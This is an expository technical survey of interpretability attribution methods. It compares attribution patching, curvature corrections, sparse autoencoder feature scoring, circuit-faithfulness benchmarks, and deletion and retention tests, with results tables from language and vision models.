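Researchers who study the inner workings of language models also score hidden activations, usually to find out which parts of the model produce a behaviour. These parts may be attention heads, which move information between token positions, or neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks that alternate with the attention layers. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, many researchers instead score features, which are directions in activation space learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers use the scores to decide which components belong to a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task.

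### From activation patching to attribution patching

Activation patching is the exact test of a single component. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Mary". A contrasting prompt swaps the names so that the right continuation is "John". A researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the original with one attention head's activation replaced by its value from the contrasting prompt. The change in the log-probability of "Mary" is the effect of that head.

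Testing each component takes a separate run, and the test has to cover many prompts. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. GPT-2 Small also has 36,864 MLP neurons, and a sparse autoencoder for one layer of a larger model may have more than 100,000 features.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and δ = a′ − a. Write M(a) for the target output as a function of this activation, and g for its gradient at a. The same Taylor expansion that linked activation times gradient to ablation gives

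$$M(a') - M(a) \approx g\cdot\delta = -(a - a')\cdot g.$$

This is activation times gradient with the contrasting prompt as the baseline. The minus sign appears because patching measures the change from removing a component's contribution. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of components. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) remark in *Matryoshka Attribution* that interpretability researchers rediscovered input times gradient and renamed it attribution patching.

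A contrasting prompt is often a better baseline than zero because the difference between the two prompts determines which behavior the scores measure. A head that only detects that a name should come next behaves similarly on both prompts, so its δ and its score are close to zero. Heads that track which name appears twice have a large δ.

As with removal, the estimate is exact only if M is linear between a and a′. In the previous section's example, M(a) = a² where a changes from 3 to 0, the first-order estimate is −18, twice the true change of −9. The next term of the Taylor series is half the second derivative times δ², which is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9. Adding it gives −18 + 9 = −9, which equals the true change because a² has no higher-order terms.

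The estimate's accuracy also depends on the direction of the patch. If a goes from 0 to 3, the true change is +9, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Attribution patching can therefore overstate a component's effect or miss it entirely, depending on which of the two prompts is used to compute the gradient.

### How large are the errors?

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors on models from five families, ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. The three tasks were indirect object identification (the name task above), completing factual statements, and completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer later years. The contrasting prompt swapped the names in the name task and replaced the token at position 3 with a random one in the other two. The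 target output was the log-probability of the correct next token.

The main measure, top-5 relative error, averages the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest true patching effects, then divides by the range of the true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching had errors from 7.41% to 68.65%. Errors were 15% to 22% on the name task, but 42% to 69% on factual statements. The lowest figure, for Gemma-2-2B on the year task, should be treated with caution because the paper notes that the task requires two-digit numbers to be single tokens, but Gemma's tokenizer splits them. The next lowest is 14.80%.

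| Model and task | Attribution patching | With one-step correction | With five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
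| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

The version of integrated gradients in the last column moves only one head's activation from a to a′, so with enough steps it must equal the true patching effect. Yet it removes little of the error on factual statements, and on the name task with Pythia-410M, going from 10 to 35 steps raised the error slightly, from 17.26% to 18.47%. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or the reference measurement and the gradient estimate don't describe quite the same patch. The largest errors may therefore overstate how much error the linear approximation causes.

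The estimates are much more accurate for typical components than for the top five. When Zhang and Wang compared each estimate with that component's own effect, the median error for attention heads was 4% to 7%, depending on the model. But for the outputs of whole MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 46%, and for the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer, it was 42% to 45%. The effects of the most important components tend to be harder to estimate, partly because a large effect often comes with a large δ, and the second-order error grows with the square of δ.

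Changing an MLP neuron's value after its activation function gave median errors of 4% to 6%, while changing it before gave 33% to 35%. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the activation function's non-linearity.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main explanation, which is that the error comes mostly from the downstream network rather than from curvature at the patched component. As evidence, Zhang and Wang report that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and that a correction based on the activation function alone gave errors above 750%. But their correction is ½f″(z)δ², where f is the activation function and z its input. By the chain rule, f″ should be multiplied by the slope of the target output with respect to the neuron's output. Without that factor, the correction has the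 wrong units, so its failure is little evidence about whether local curvature matters. It is safer to conclude that a correction should use the curvature of the whole path from component to output, which includes both sources.

### Correcting for curvature

For an activation with many dimensions, the second derivative becomes a matrix H, called the Hessian, and the expansion is

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder}.$$

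Zhang and Wang compute the correction without building this matrix, which would be enormous. They take the dot product of the gradient g with δ and differentiate the result with respect to a. This gives the vector Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product, and the dot product of Hδ with δ gives the correction. On Pythia-410M, computing the corrected estimate for all components took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching.

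The correction reduced the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function. It reduced the error by only 2% to 7% for neurons patched after that function, where the estimate was already good.

On the name task with Pythia-410M, however, the one-step correction raised the top-5 error from 22.34% to 47.48%. A second-order expansion can be less accurate than a first-order one if δ is large enough for the higher-order terms to dominate. For M(a) = a⁵ with a going from 1 to 0, the true change is −1 and the first-order estimate is −5. The second-order term is ½ × 20 = 10, so the corrected estimate is +5, which is further off and has the wrong sign.

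The remedy is to divide the change into K equal steps and apply the correction at each. With five steps, the estimate for a⁵ is −0.85. If the third derivative is bounded, the bound on the error falls with the square of K, so five steps reduce the bound by a factor of 25. On Pythia-410M, five steps lowered the top-5 error to 18.03%, slightly below that of attribution patching without correction.

Correcting every component in one pass also mixes in interactions that don't occur when a researcher patches one component alone. To reach models with eight billion parameters, Zhang and Wang describe computing the Hessian-vector product for all components together and reading off each one's part. In the earlier example of f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the first-order estimate for setting x₁ alone to zero is exactly right. If zero is the contrasting value for both inputs, the joint product assigns x₁ a correction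 of +3, half of its interaction with x₂, which changes the estimate from the correct −6 to −3. Computing a separate product for each component avoids this error, but the amount of computation then grows with the number of components again.

Zhang and Wang also turn the correction into a warning sign. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

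$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}.$$

In the a² example this is 9/18 = 0.5, and the error is half of the estimate. In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, flagging components with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But 40% of all components were flagged, and only 36% of those had estimates that were off by that much. The score worked far better without the components that had the smallest changes or effects.

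The paper recommends computing the score for every component and correcting only those the score flags. But the numerator of the score is twice the correction, so computing the score already gives the corrected estimate. The score is more useful for choosing which components get several correction steps or an exact patching run.

### What do the errors mean for circuits?

To define a circuit, researchers need a cutoff for which components to include. If they keep the top 20 heads, a ranking error that swaps the 2nd and 3rd heads doesn't change the circuit, but one that moves a head from 15th to 25th does.

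Zhang and Wang give the example of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which earlier work had identified as part of the circuit for the name task. The paper labels it a duplicate-token head, but it is a previous-token head, which passes information about each token to the next position. Patching it has an effect of 0.765, which ranks it 7th of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174, less than a quarter of the true value, and ranks the head 27th. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have been a clear sign that the attribution patching estimate was unreliable.

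A top-20 circuit based on attribution patching would leave this head out. In the original analysis of the circuit, previous-token heads feed other heads that help the model recognise a repeated name. An account of the mechanism could therefore miss part of that process, even though 19 of the 20 heads matched the exact ranking. Agreement was worse on the year task, where attribution patching found 70% of GPT-2 Small's top five heads and only 52% of its top ten. Five-step correction raised these figures to 83% and 59%.

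So attribution patching can produce a shortlist, but researchers should patch the candidates directly to decide which belong in a circuit. The shortlist has to be much longer than the intended circuit, since a list of 25 would still have missed the head ranked 27th. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so a researcher can patch them all. The estimate is most useful for neurons, features and connections between components, where exact patching is too slow.

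### Sparse autoencoder features

For individual features, the estimates can be very accurate. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on the name task. The correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. One feature is usually a small part of a layer's activation, so removing it causes a small change, which a linear approximation can estimate well. However, the correlation mainly reflects the features with large effects, so the estimates may still rank the weak ones incorrectly.

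Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a similar result across four model-autoencoder pairs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The gradient estimate predicted the right direction of change for 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect.

The estimate can fail when it is used to predict the effect on another feature instead of on the model's output. Many autoencoders use a TopK rule, which keeps the k features with the largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so the third is set to zero. If removing a feature in an earlier layer lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's value falls from 3 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A gradient estimate holds the selection fixed, so it predicts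 only that the second feature falls by 0.2.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders at adjacent layers. Removing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that switched on or off accounted for most of the squared change. They accounted for only 5% with ReLU autoencoders, whose features fade to zero instead of jumping.

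Li therefore uses the gradient to predict every feature's new score, including those of features that are off, and then applies the TopK rule again. On one pair from Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But when Li wrote these more accurate feature predictions back into the model, they predicted its output less accurately on a subject–verb agreement task. The features that switched on or off changed the reconstructed activation by more than the model's own activation had changed. The jumps therefore come partly from the autoencoder rather than the model, and the simpler estimate is still better for predicting the output, at least on this task. Li also reports that much of an attribution graph is lost in transfer between autoencoders with different random seeds.

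### Do the top-ranked components work together?

Patching one component at a time doesn't show whether the top-ranked components can perform a task together. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests this directly. It keeps the k highest-ranked components, replaces all others with their activations from the contrasting prompt, and measures how far the model still prefers the original answer. Let D be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the contrasting answer. Then

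$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{D_k - D_0}{D_{\text{all}} - D_0},$$

which is 0 when every component is replaced and 1 when none is. The benchmark's main score, called CPR, is the area under this curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A random order gets about 0.25.

Arora and colleagues compared many methods on the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks are the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The components are attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the input.

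Arora and colleagues also introduced compactness, a score that measures how often the model still scores the original answer higher than the alternative, with more weight given to small circuits. They argue that CPR should be supplemented this way because the logit difference has no upper limit and large circuits dominate the area. A CPR well above 1 means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right answer is larger than the full model's, which can happen if the ranking puts components that reduce this difference last.

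| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient (attribution patching) | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Node Pruning (learned mask) | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Differentiable binary masking (learned mask) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (learned mask) | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Both columns are averages on the validation set. Input times gradient does little better than a random order, and on the name task it does no better, with a CPR of about 0.25 for GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-2B. This seems to contradict the finding that attribution patching identifies 19 of the top 20 heads in GPT-2 Small on the same task. The discrepancy probably arises because the benchmark includes MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues found that the gradient methods that performed poorly disagreed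 with their own method about MLP blocks but not about attention heads. This fits the 46% error that Zhang and Wang measured for MLP outputs. A circuit can have all the right heads and still fail if an essential MLP block is ranked too low.

Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two prompts raises CPR from 0.46 to 1.30, and using 30 points doesn't raise it further. This version of integrated gradients moves the whole input from one prompt to the other, so all components change together and the compute needed doesn't depend on the number of components.

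RelP, GIM and AttnLRP need only one backward pass, but they change how gradients are computed in it. When the softmax that sets the attention weights saturates, the ordinary gradient can almost vanish even if that attention pattern is essential. If one weight is 0.999, for example, its slope with respect to its own score is only about 0.001. GIM computes the backward pass as if the softmax were less extreme. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention and splits the credit between the attention weights and the information they carry. RelP treats the attention weights as constants, so components get no credit for influencing where a head attends. When Arora and colleagues let gradients flow through the attention weights again, RelP's CPR rose from 0.72 to 0.85.

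These methods don't necessarily estimate single effects better. For individual heads, Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a larger top-5 error than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, even though GIM scores nearly three times as high in the table. GIM is designed to produce rankings that yield good circuits, and a score can be useful for that without matching the effect of any one patch.

Even exact patching is limited by testing components one at a time. When Arora and colleagues ranked components by the measured effect of replacing each one in the original run, CPR averaged about 1.15 across the 12 combinations, below ten-step integrated gradients. When they instead restored each component in the contrasting run, the average was about 0.28, close to chance. Restoring one component has no effect if the task needs several at once, and replacing one has no effect if another can substitute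 for it. Much of the gap between input times gradient and the best methods therefore comes from testing components individually, and estimating each patch's effect more accurately can't close that part of the gap.

Learned masks test components jointly. They give each component a weight that blends its original activation with the contrasting one, and use gradient descent to find weights that preserve the answer. Matryoshka Attribution varies the number of components to keep during training, so that one ranking works for circuits of every size. It took 500 training steps per task. It leads in CPR partly because it optimises the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. On compactness it is only just ahead of ten-step integrated gradients, and the other two masks score lower than GIM and AttnLRP.

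Second-order correction also helps on this benchmark. Zhang and Wang scored connections between components and found that the five-step version beat both attribution patching and integrated gradients on two measures in five of the six settings they tested. They computed the correction separately for each connection, which avoids the mixing of interactions described above.

### Would the activation or the gradient do alone?

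How well activation times gradient predicts the effect depends on how one changes the component. To first order, the effect of any intervention is the gradient times the change it makes to the activation.

| Intervention | Change in the activation | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: add a fixed amount ε | ε | ε × gradient |
| Ablation to zero | −a | −activation × gradient |
| Activation patching | a′ − a | (a′ − a) × gradient |

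The earlier distinction between sensitivity and contribution is clearest for a feature that is switched off. If its activation is 0 and its gradient is 2, ablating it does nothing, but adding 1 to it raises the output by about 2. The right way to rank features is by gradient alone for steering by a fixed amount, and by activation times gradient for removal. Activation alone measures how strongly a feature is present, not its effect on the output.

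Researchers nevertheless often choose features by their activations. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared this practice with GradSAE, which ranks features by activation times gradient. The comparison used an autoencoder for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct and reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly. About 103 features were active on a typical input. When each method selected half that number, only 18.06% of the features chosen by activation were also chosen by GradSAE. Random choices would not necessarily overlap by half, because both rankings average over all tokens of the prompt and may therefore draw on many more than 103 features.

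Masking the selected features shows which ranking better identifies the features that affect the answer. When Shu and colleagues set the top ten features by activation to zero, the model still gave the exact answer to 92% of the questions, compared with 51% when they chose the ten by activation times gradient. The gap was wider in later layers. At layer 31, masking the larger set left 70% of the answers intact when they chose features by activation, and 7% when they chose by activation times gradient.

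Activations mostly reflect the text the model is reading. For different questions about the same passage, the top features ranked by activation overlapped by 90%, while those ranked by activation times gradient overlapped by 50%. The product varies with the answer because it includes the gradient of that answer.

Ranking features by the product also worked better for steering than ranking by activation alone, but neither worked well. Shu and colleagues replaced the top features for one question with those from another question about the same passage, to try to make the model answer the other question. With ten features, this succeeded in 8% of cases for the product and 5% for activation. They didn't test ranking by the gradient alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the activation is needed.

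Activation data also have a more basic limitation. Suppose the second of two activations, h₂, is 0 in every prompt a researcher collects. The functions h₁ and h₁ + 5h₂ then give identical outputs on all the data, but steering along h₂ changes only the second function's output. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observed activations and outputs don't always determine the effect of moving the activations in a direction the data don't cover. Gradients supply the missing information because they measure how the actual network responds in every direction.

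Guo and colleagues also compared the gradient with a linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activation by regression. For single-feature ablations, the probe predicted the right direction in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is probably partly because the probe uses only the last token's position, so it predicts no change when a feature is active only at earlier positions. Features selected by the gradient estimate also had larger ablation effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

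Activations do have an advantage for detecting whether a concept is present. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built directions for concepts such as gender, language and emotion in ten language models, over 15 tasks. One method averaged the difference in activations between matched examples, such as a sentence with "she" and the same sentence with "he". Others used the difference in gradients with respect to either the activations or the model's parameters. They tested how well each direction detected the concept and how much it changed the probability of the target word.

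Drechsel and Herbold found that activation differences were best for detection and parameter gradients were best for intervention. When they used simple averaging, activation gradients produced about twice the intervention effect of activations, but this advantage largely disappeared when they used all layers together instead of choosing one.

The comparison somewhat favors the gradient method. A sentence with "she" and one with "he" have the same activations until the pronoun appears, so the activation method has to use activations at the pronoun, but an intervention has to act before it. The gradient method uses the position where the model is about to predict the pronoun, which suits intervention better. The experiment also builds new directions instead of ranking existing heads or features, so it is only indirect evidence for using gradients to choose interventions.

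## Which method best identifies the inputs a prediction depends on?

As with internal components, a researcher can change one input and measure the effect on the output. Judging a whole ranking of words or pixels is harder, because inputs interact and nobody has a list of the ones the network used. Researchers have devised several tests for these rankings, but which method does best depends on the test.

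### How researchers test a ranking

Deletion tests remove the highest-ranked inputs a few at a time and measure how fast the output falls. Retention tests keep the highest-ranked inputs, remove everything else, and measure how much of the output remains. The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for retention.

The two tests can disagree about the same ranking. In the earlier example of f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), either input is enough for an output of 1. The output therefore stays at 1 whether we delete the top-ranked input or keep only that input, so the ranking appears to fail the first test completely and pass the second perfectly. A more general problem is that greying out parts of a photograph makes it unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is strange and not because evidence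 is missing.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem with a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new network has therefore already seen images with deleted pixels when it is tested. But it may learn from pixels that the original network ignored, so ROAR measures the information in the images more than the original network's use of it.

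Researchers can also plant features whose importance they know in advance. Poerner and colleagues joined fragments of documents on different topics and checked whether the highest-scoring word for a topic came from a fragment on that topic. LRP and DeepLIFT were among the most effective methods. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) added artificial shortcuts to training texts, so that a model could infer the label from the shortcut. Some of the most popular methods failed to rank even the simplest shortcuts highly. These tests can mislead because planted features are usually simpler than natural evidence, so a method that finds an odd token may still miss a subtle argument.

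Other tests measure whether an explanation is useful. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues showed people saliency maps and then had them predict a classifier's output on new images. The benefit of the maps varied widely between tasks. Such results depend partly on how the researchers display the maps and on what the participants already know. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues instead used a student model that learns to imitate the original model. The student sees the explanations during training but not during the test, and the gain in its accuracy measures their value. This gain depends on how the student uses the saliency scores, and a hint that makes the task easier to learn could raise the student's accuracy without describing the original model.

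### Three gradient methods on language models

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran deletion and retention tests on six language models. The main one was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The tasks were completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage, and classifying film reviews. They deleted a token by replacing its embedding with zeros, and measured the probability of the correct next token. When the prompt contained a passage or review, they deleted tokens only from that text.

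The table shows the retention area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Model and task | Random order | Vanilla gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | Layer-wise Target Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 8.56 | 10.80 | 8.69 | 14.57 | 28.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passages | 1.75 | −3.27 | 29.15 | 61.61 | 74.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reviews | 1.49 | 0.06 | 1.69 | 11.12 | 30.17 |
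| Llama-2-7B, facts | 7.47 | 6.61 | 9.00 | 13.72 | 28.81 |
| Llama-2-7B, passages | 1.30 | −1.39 | 2.43 | 16.21 | 32.35 |
| Llama-2-7B, reviews | −1.18 | 8.74 | −18.54 | 15.89 | 26.32 |
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 8.12 | 7.19 | 7.41 | 8.63 | 15.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, passages | 1.11 | −22.33 | 1.17 | 8.60 | 81.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, facts | 9.79 | 7.23 | 5.40 | 9.10 | 31.03 |
| Mistral-7B, facts | 6.71 | 7.35 | 11.87 | 28.42 | 36.07 |
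| Mistral-7B, passages | 0.05 | −3.63 | 4.79 | 47.31 | 62.91 |
| GPT-2 Large, facts | 7.88 | 7.34 | 7.57 | 10.05 | 18.23 |

Integrated gradients ranks first among the three standard gradient methods in all 12 rows. Input times gradient ranks above the vanilla gradient in nine rows and below it in three. On Llama-3.1-8B, which of these two ranks higher differs between the factual statements and the passages.

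A random order is the baseline for these scores. It should score about zero, because deleting k random tokens out of n leaves the same kind of input as keeping n − k random tokens. It does for passages and reviews, but for facts it scores between 6.71 and 9.79, probably because these prompts are so short that it makes a difference whether a curve counts the intact prompt as one of its points. The 8.69 for input times gradient on Llama-3.1-8B is therefore no better than chance, and its retention area of 21.27 is slightly below the random order's 22.78. The vanilla gradient beats the random order in only three of the 12 rows.

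Some of the scores are far below chance. Reversing a ranking swaps the deletion and retention areas, which flips the sign of the total. On Llama-2's film reviews, input times gradient would therefore score about +18.5 with its ranking reversed, more than integrated gradients. On Qwen3's passages, the reversed vanilla gradient would score about +22, while integrated gradients scores 8.60. In these cases the rankings contain information about which tokens matter, but they tend to put the most important tokens last. For the vanilla gradient, saturation could produce this pattern, since the gradient is small for tokens that have already determined the answer.

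The poor results for input times gradient are surprising because the method estimates the effect of zeroing an embedding, which is the change this test makes. The gradient at the full prompt probably predicts this effect poorly. Integrated gradients also has the advantage of shrinking all the embeddings together along its path, which is closer to deleting many tokens.

A better backward pass can also help. Jantsch and colleagues propose a method called Layer-wise Target Propagation, which, like input times gradient, takes the dot product of each token's embedding and a vector from a single backward pass. It changes that pass to address problems that multiplications, normalisation and smooth activation functions cause for input times gradient. It splits the credit wherever the network multiplies two quantities, so in the earlier example of f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), each input gets 3 instead of 6.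 It also treats the scale in each normalisation step as a constant, and in gated MLP blocks it replaces the slope of the activation function with the ratio of output to input, as ε-LRP does. On factual statements, these changes raise the score on Llama-3.1-8B from 8.69 to 28.09.

Averaged attention weights beat the new method on film reviews with Llama-2, scoring 31.85, and DePass, which splits the forward pass into separate contributions, beat it on facts with Qwen3, scoring 20.50. Averaged attention also beat integrated gradients on all three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. The results come from a single run without confidence intervals, so small gaps mean little. It is also hard for any method to stand out on the film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, because the probability of the correct answer averaged 84% even as the researchers deleted the review in random order.

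Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested attribution methods on models' mistakes instead of correct answers. Their target output was the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a better alternative. For 60 failures from benchmarks of instruction following, programming, mathematics and multi-step tool use, they masked the top-ranked input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

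| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases where the first choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Vanilla gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In one case, a user asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, but the model used a comma. The vanilla gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both LRP variants put more weight on "not allowed" and "commas".

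The success rates differ by two cases out of 60, so the number of masked tokens is more informative. Tan and colleagues describe the gradient approach as taking norms, which discard the sign. Some of the masked tokens may therefore have counted against the mistake, which could explain part of the gap in the number masked. The comparison doesn't include a random order or input times gradient. A change in the model's first choice also doesn't mean the new choice is correct. And the approach needs a single replacement token that corrects the answer, which Tan and colleagues could find for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

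### Pixels or patches

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a similar comparison on images, with confidence intervals. It derives new attribution methods by treating the backward pass as a two-player game, and compares them with established methods on 565 photographs. One test deletes pixels in order of their scores and averages the class logit over the first fifth of the deletions. Another deletes 39 × 39 pixel patches in order of their total score until none remain. A third measures how much of the total score lies inside an outline of the object. The table gives results for ResNet-50, with 95% intervals in brackets.

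| Method | Pixel deletion (lower is better) | Patch deletion (lower is better) | Share of score inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 5.91 (5.78–6.04) | 5.03 (4.90–5.15) | 48% (46–50%) |
| Integrated gradients | 5.82 (5.68–5.95) | 4.95 (4.82–5.08) | 51% (48–53%) |
| SmoothGrad | 5.19 (5.04–5.34) | 4.49 (4.36–4.61) | 54% (53–56%) |
| Grad-CAM | 6.15 (6.03–6.26) | 4.34 (4.22–4.47) | 66% (65–68%) |
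| LRP-γ | 4.43 (4.28–4.59) | 3.93 (3.81–4.05) | 70% (68–72%) |

LRP-γ, a variant that gives extra weight to positive connections, leads on all three measures here. Grad-CAM, however, ranks last when the test deletes pixels and second when it deletes patches. The reversal is clearer on VGG-16, an older network, where the vanilla gradient beats Grad-CAM on pixel deletion (10.96 to 12.47, lower is better) but loses on patch deletion (6.47 to 5.64). The intervals don't overlap in either case. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so it can find an important region but can't rank the pixels inside it. Both deletion tests are reasonable, but reporting only one favours one kind of map.

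Integrated gradients, which did well on language models, is barely distinguishable from the vanilla gradient on ResNet-50. On VGG-16 its pixel deletion result is worse, at 11.89 compared with 10.96 for the vanilla gradient. Two details of the test put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. Its baseline is a black image, but the test replaces deleted pixels with the image's average value. The test also ranks pixels by absolute score, so it deletes a pixel that counts strongly against the class as readily as one that supports it, and deleting a pixel that counts against the class should raise the class score. Taking absolute values did not change the vanilla gradient's scores, because each was already the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels.

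The share of the score inside the object doesn't measure faithfulness, as the example of the train and its tracks showed. On a vision transformer, the best of the new game-based methods put 71% of its score inside the object, compared with 64% for the best existing method. But on pixel deletion, where lower is better, it scored 7.48, worse than AttnLRP's 6.43.

### How much of the text survives

Some tests for language models use the scores themselves as probabilities. In Soft-NS, the chance of keeping each token's embedding equals its score, and a method does well if the model's output stays close to the original. This avoids choosing a cutoff, but the result then depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, and another gives them the square roots of those scores, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Both methods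 rank the tokens the same way, but Soft-NS keeps 0.88 tokens on average with the first set of scores and 1.6 with the second, so the second is likely to preserve more of the output.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured this effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
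|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Vanilla gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat all three standard gradient methods by about half, but only because they keep roughly four times as many words. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose, scores highest but also keeps about three times as many words as the standard methods.

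To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

In the four-word example, setting α = 2 turns the second method's scores into the first's. The ranking never changes, and every method now keeps the same expected number of words. The test is repeated for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, and the overall result is the area under the curve.

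With this control, random scores have the lowest average on both models tested, Llama and Mistral, and the three gradient methods are nearly tied. On one model, the vanilla gradient averages 0.500 and both input times gradient and integrated gradients average 0.504, against 0.427 for random scores. On the other, the vanilla gradient and input times gradient both average 0.467 and integrated gradients averages 0.458, against 0.365 for random scores. The best of the three still depends on the dataset. On the first model, integrated gradients scores highest on long film reviews, input times gradient on short ones, and the vanilla gradient on yes-or-no questions.

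Integrated gradients has a clear lead in the tests by Jantsch and colleagues but almost none in those by Huang and Chan, although both studies include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and film reviews. Soft-NS depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, which may explain part of the difference. Huang and Chan also used only 16 steps for integrated gradients, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

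Controlling the amount of text still leaves some results unclear. In the corresponding deletion test, random scores average 0.499 on one model, the same as integrated gradients and slightly above the vanilla gradient (0.490) and input times gradient (0.493). On the other model, Grad-ELLM has the highest average, 0.919, but plain attention weights would score higher without the dataset of yes-or-no questions. The test divides each change in the output by the change from blanking the whole input, and the results run as high as 2.4 on that dataset but are all below 0.82 on the other four. In Huang and Chan's curves for short film reviews, most methods beat random scores only when at least half of the words remain.

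### What retraining shows about large gradients

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to large image datasets and found that many popular methods, including the vanilla gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only methods that combine many noisy copies of a map, such as a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging, clearly beat the random choice. Images are also so redundant that a network retrained on ImageNet photographs with 90% of their pixels deleted at random still classified about 63% of them correctly.

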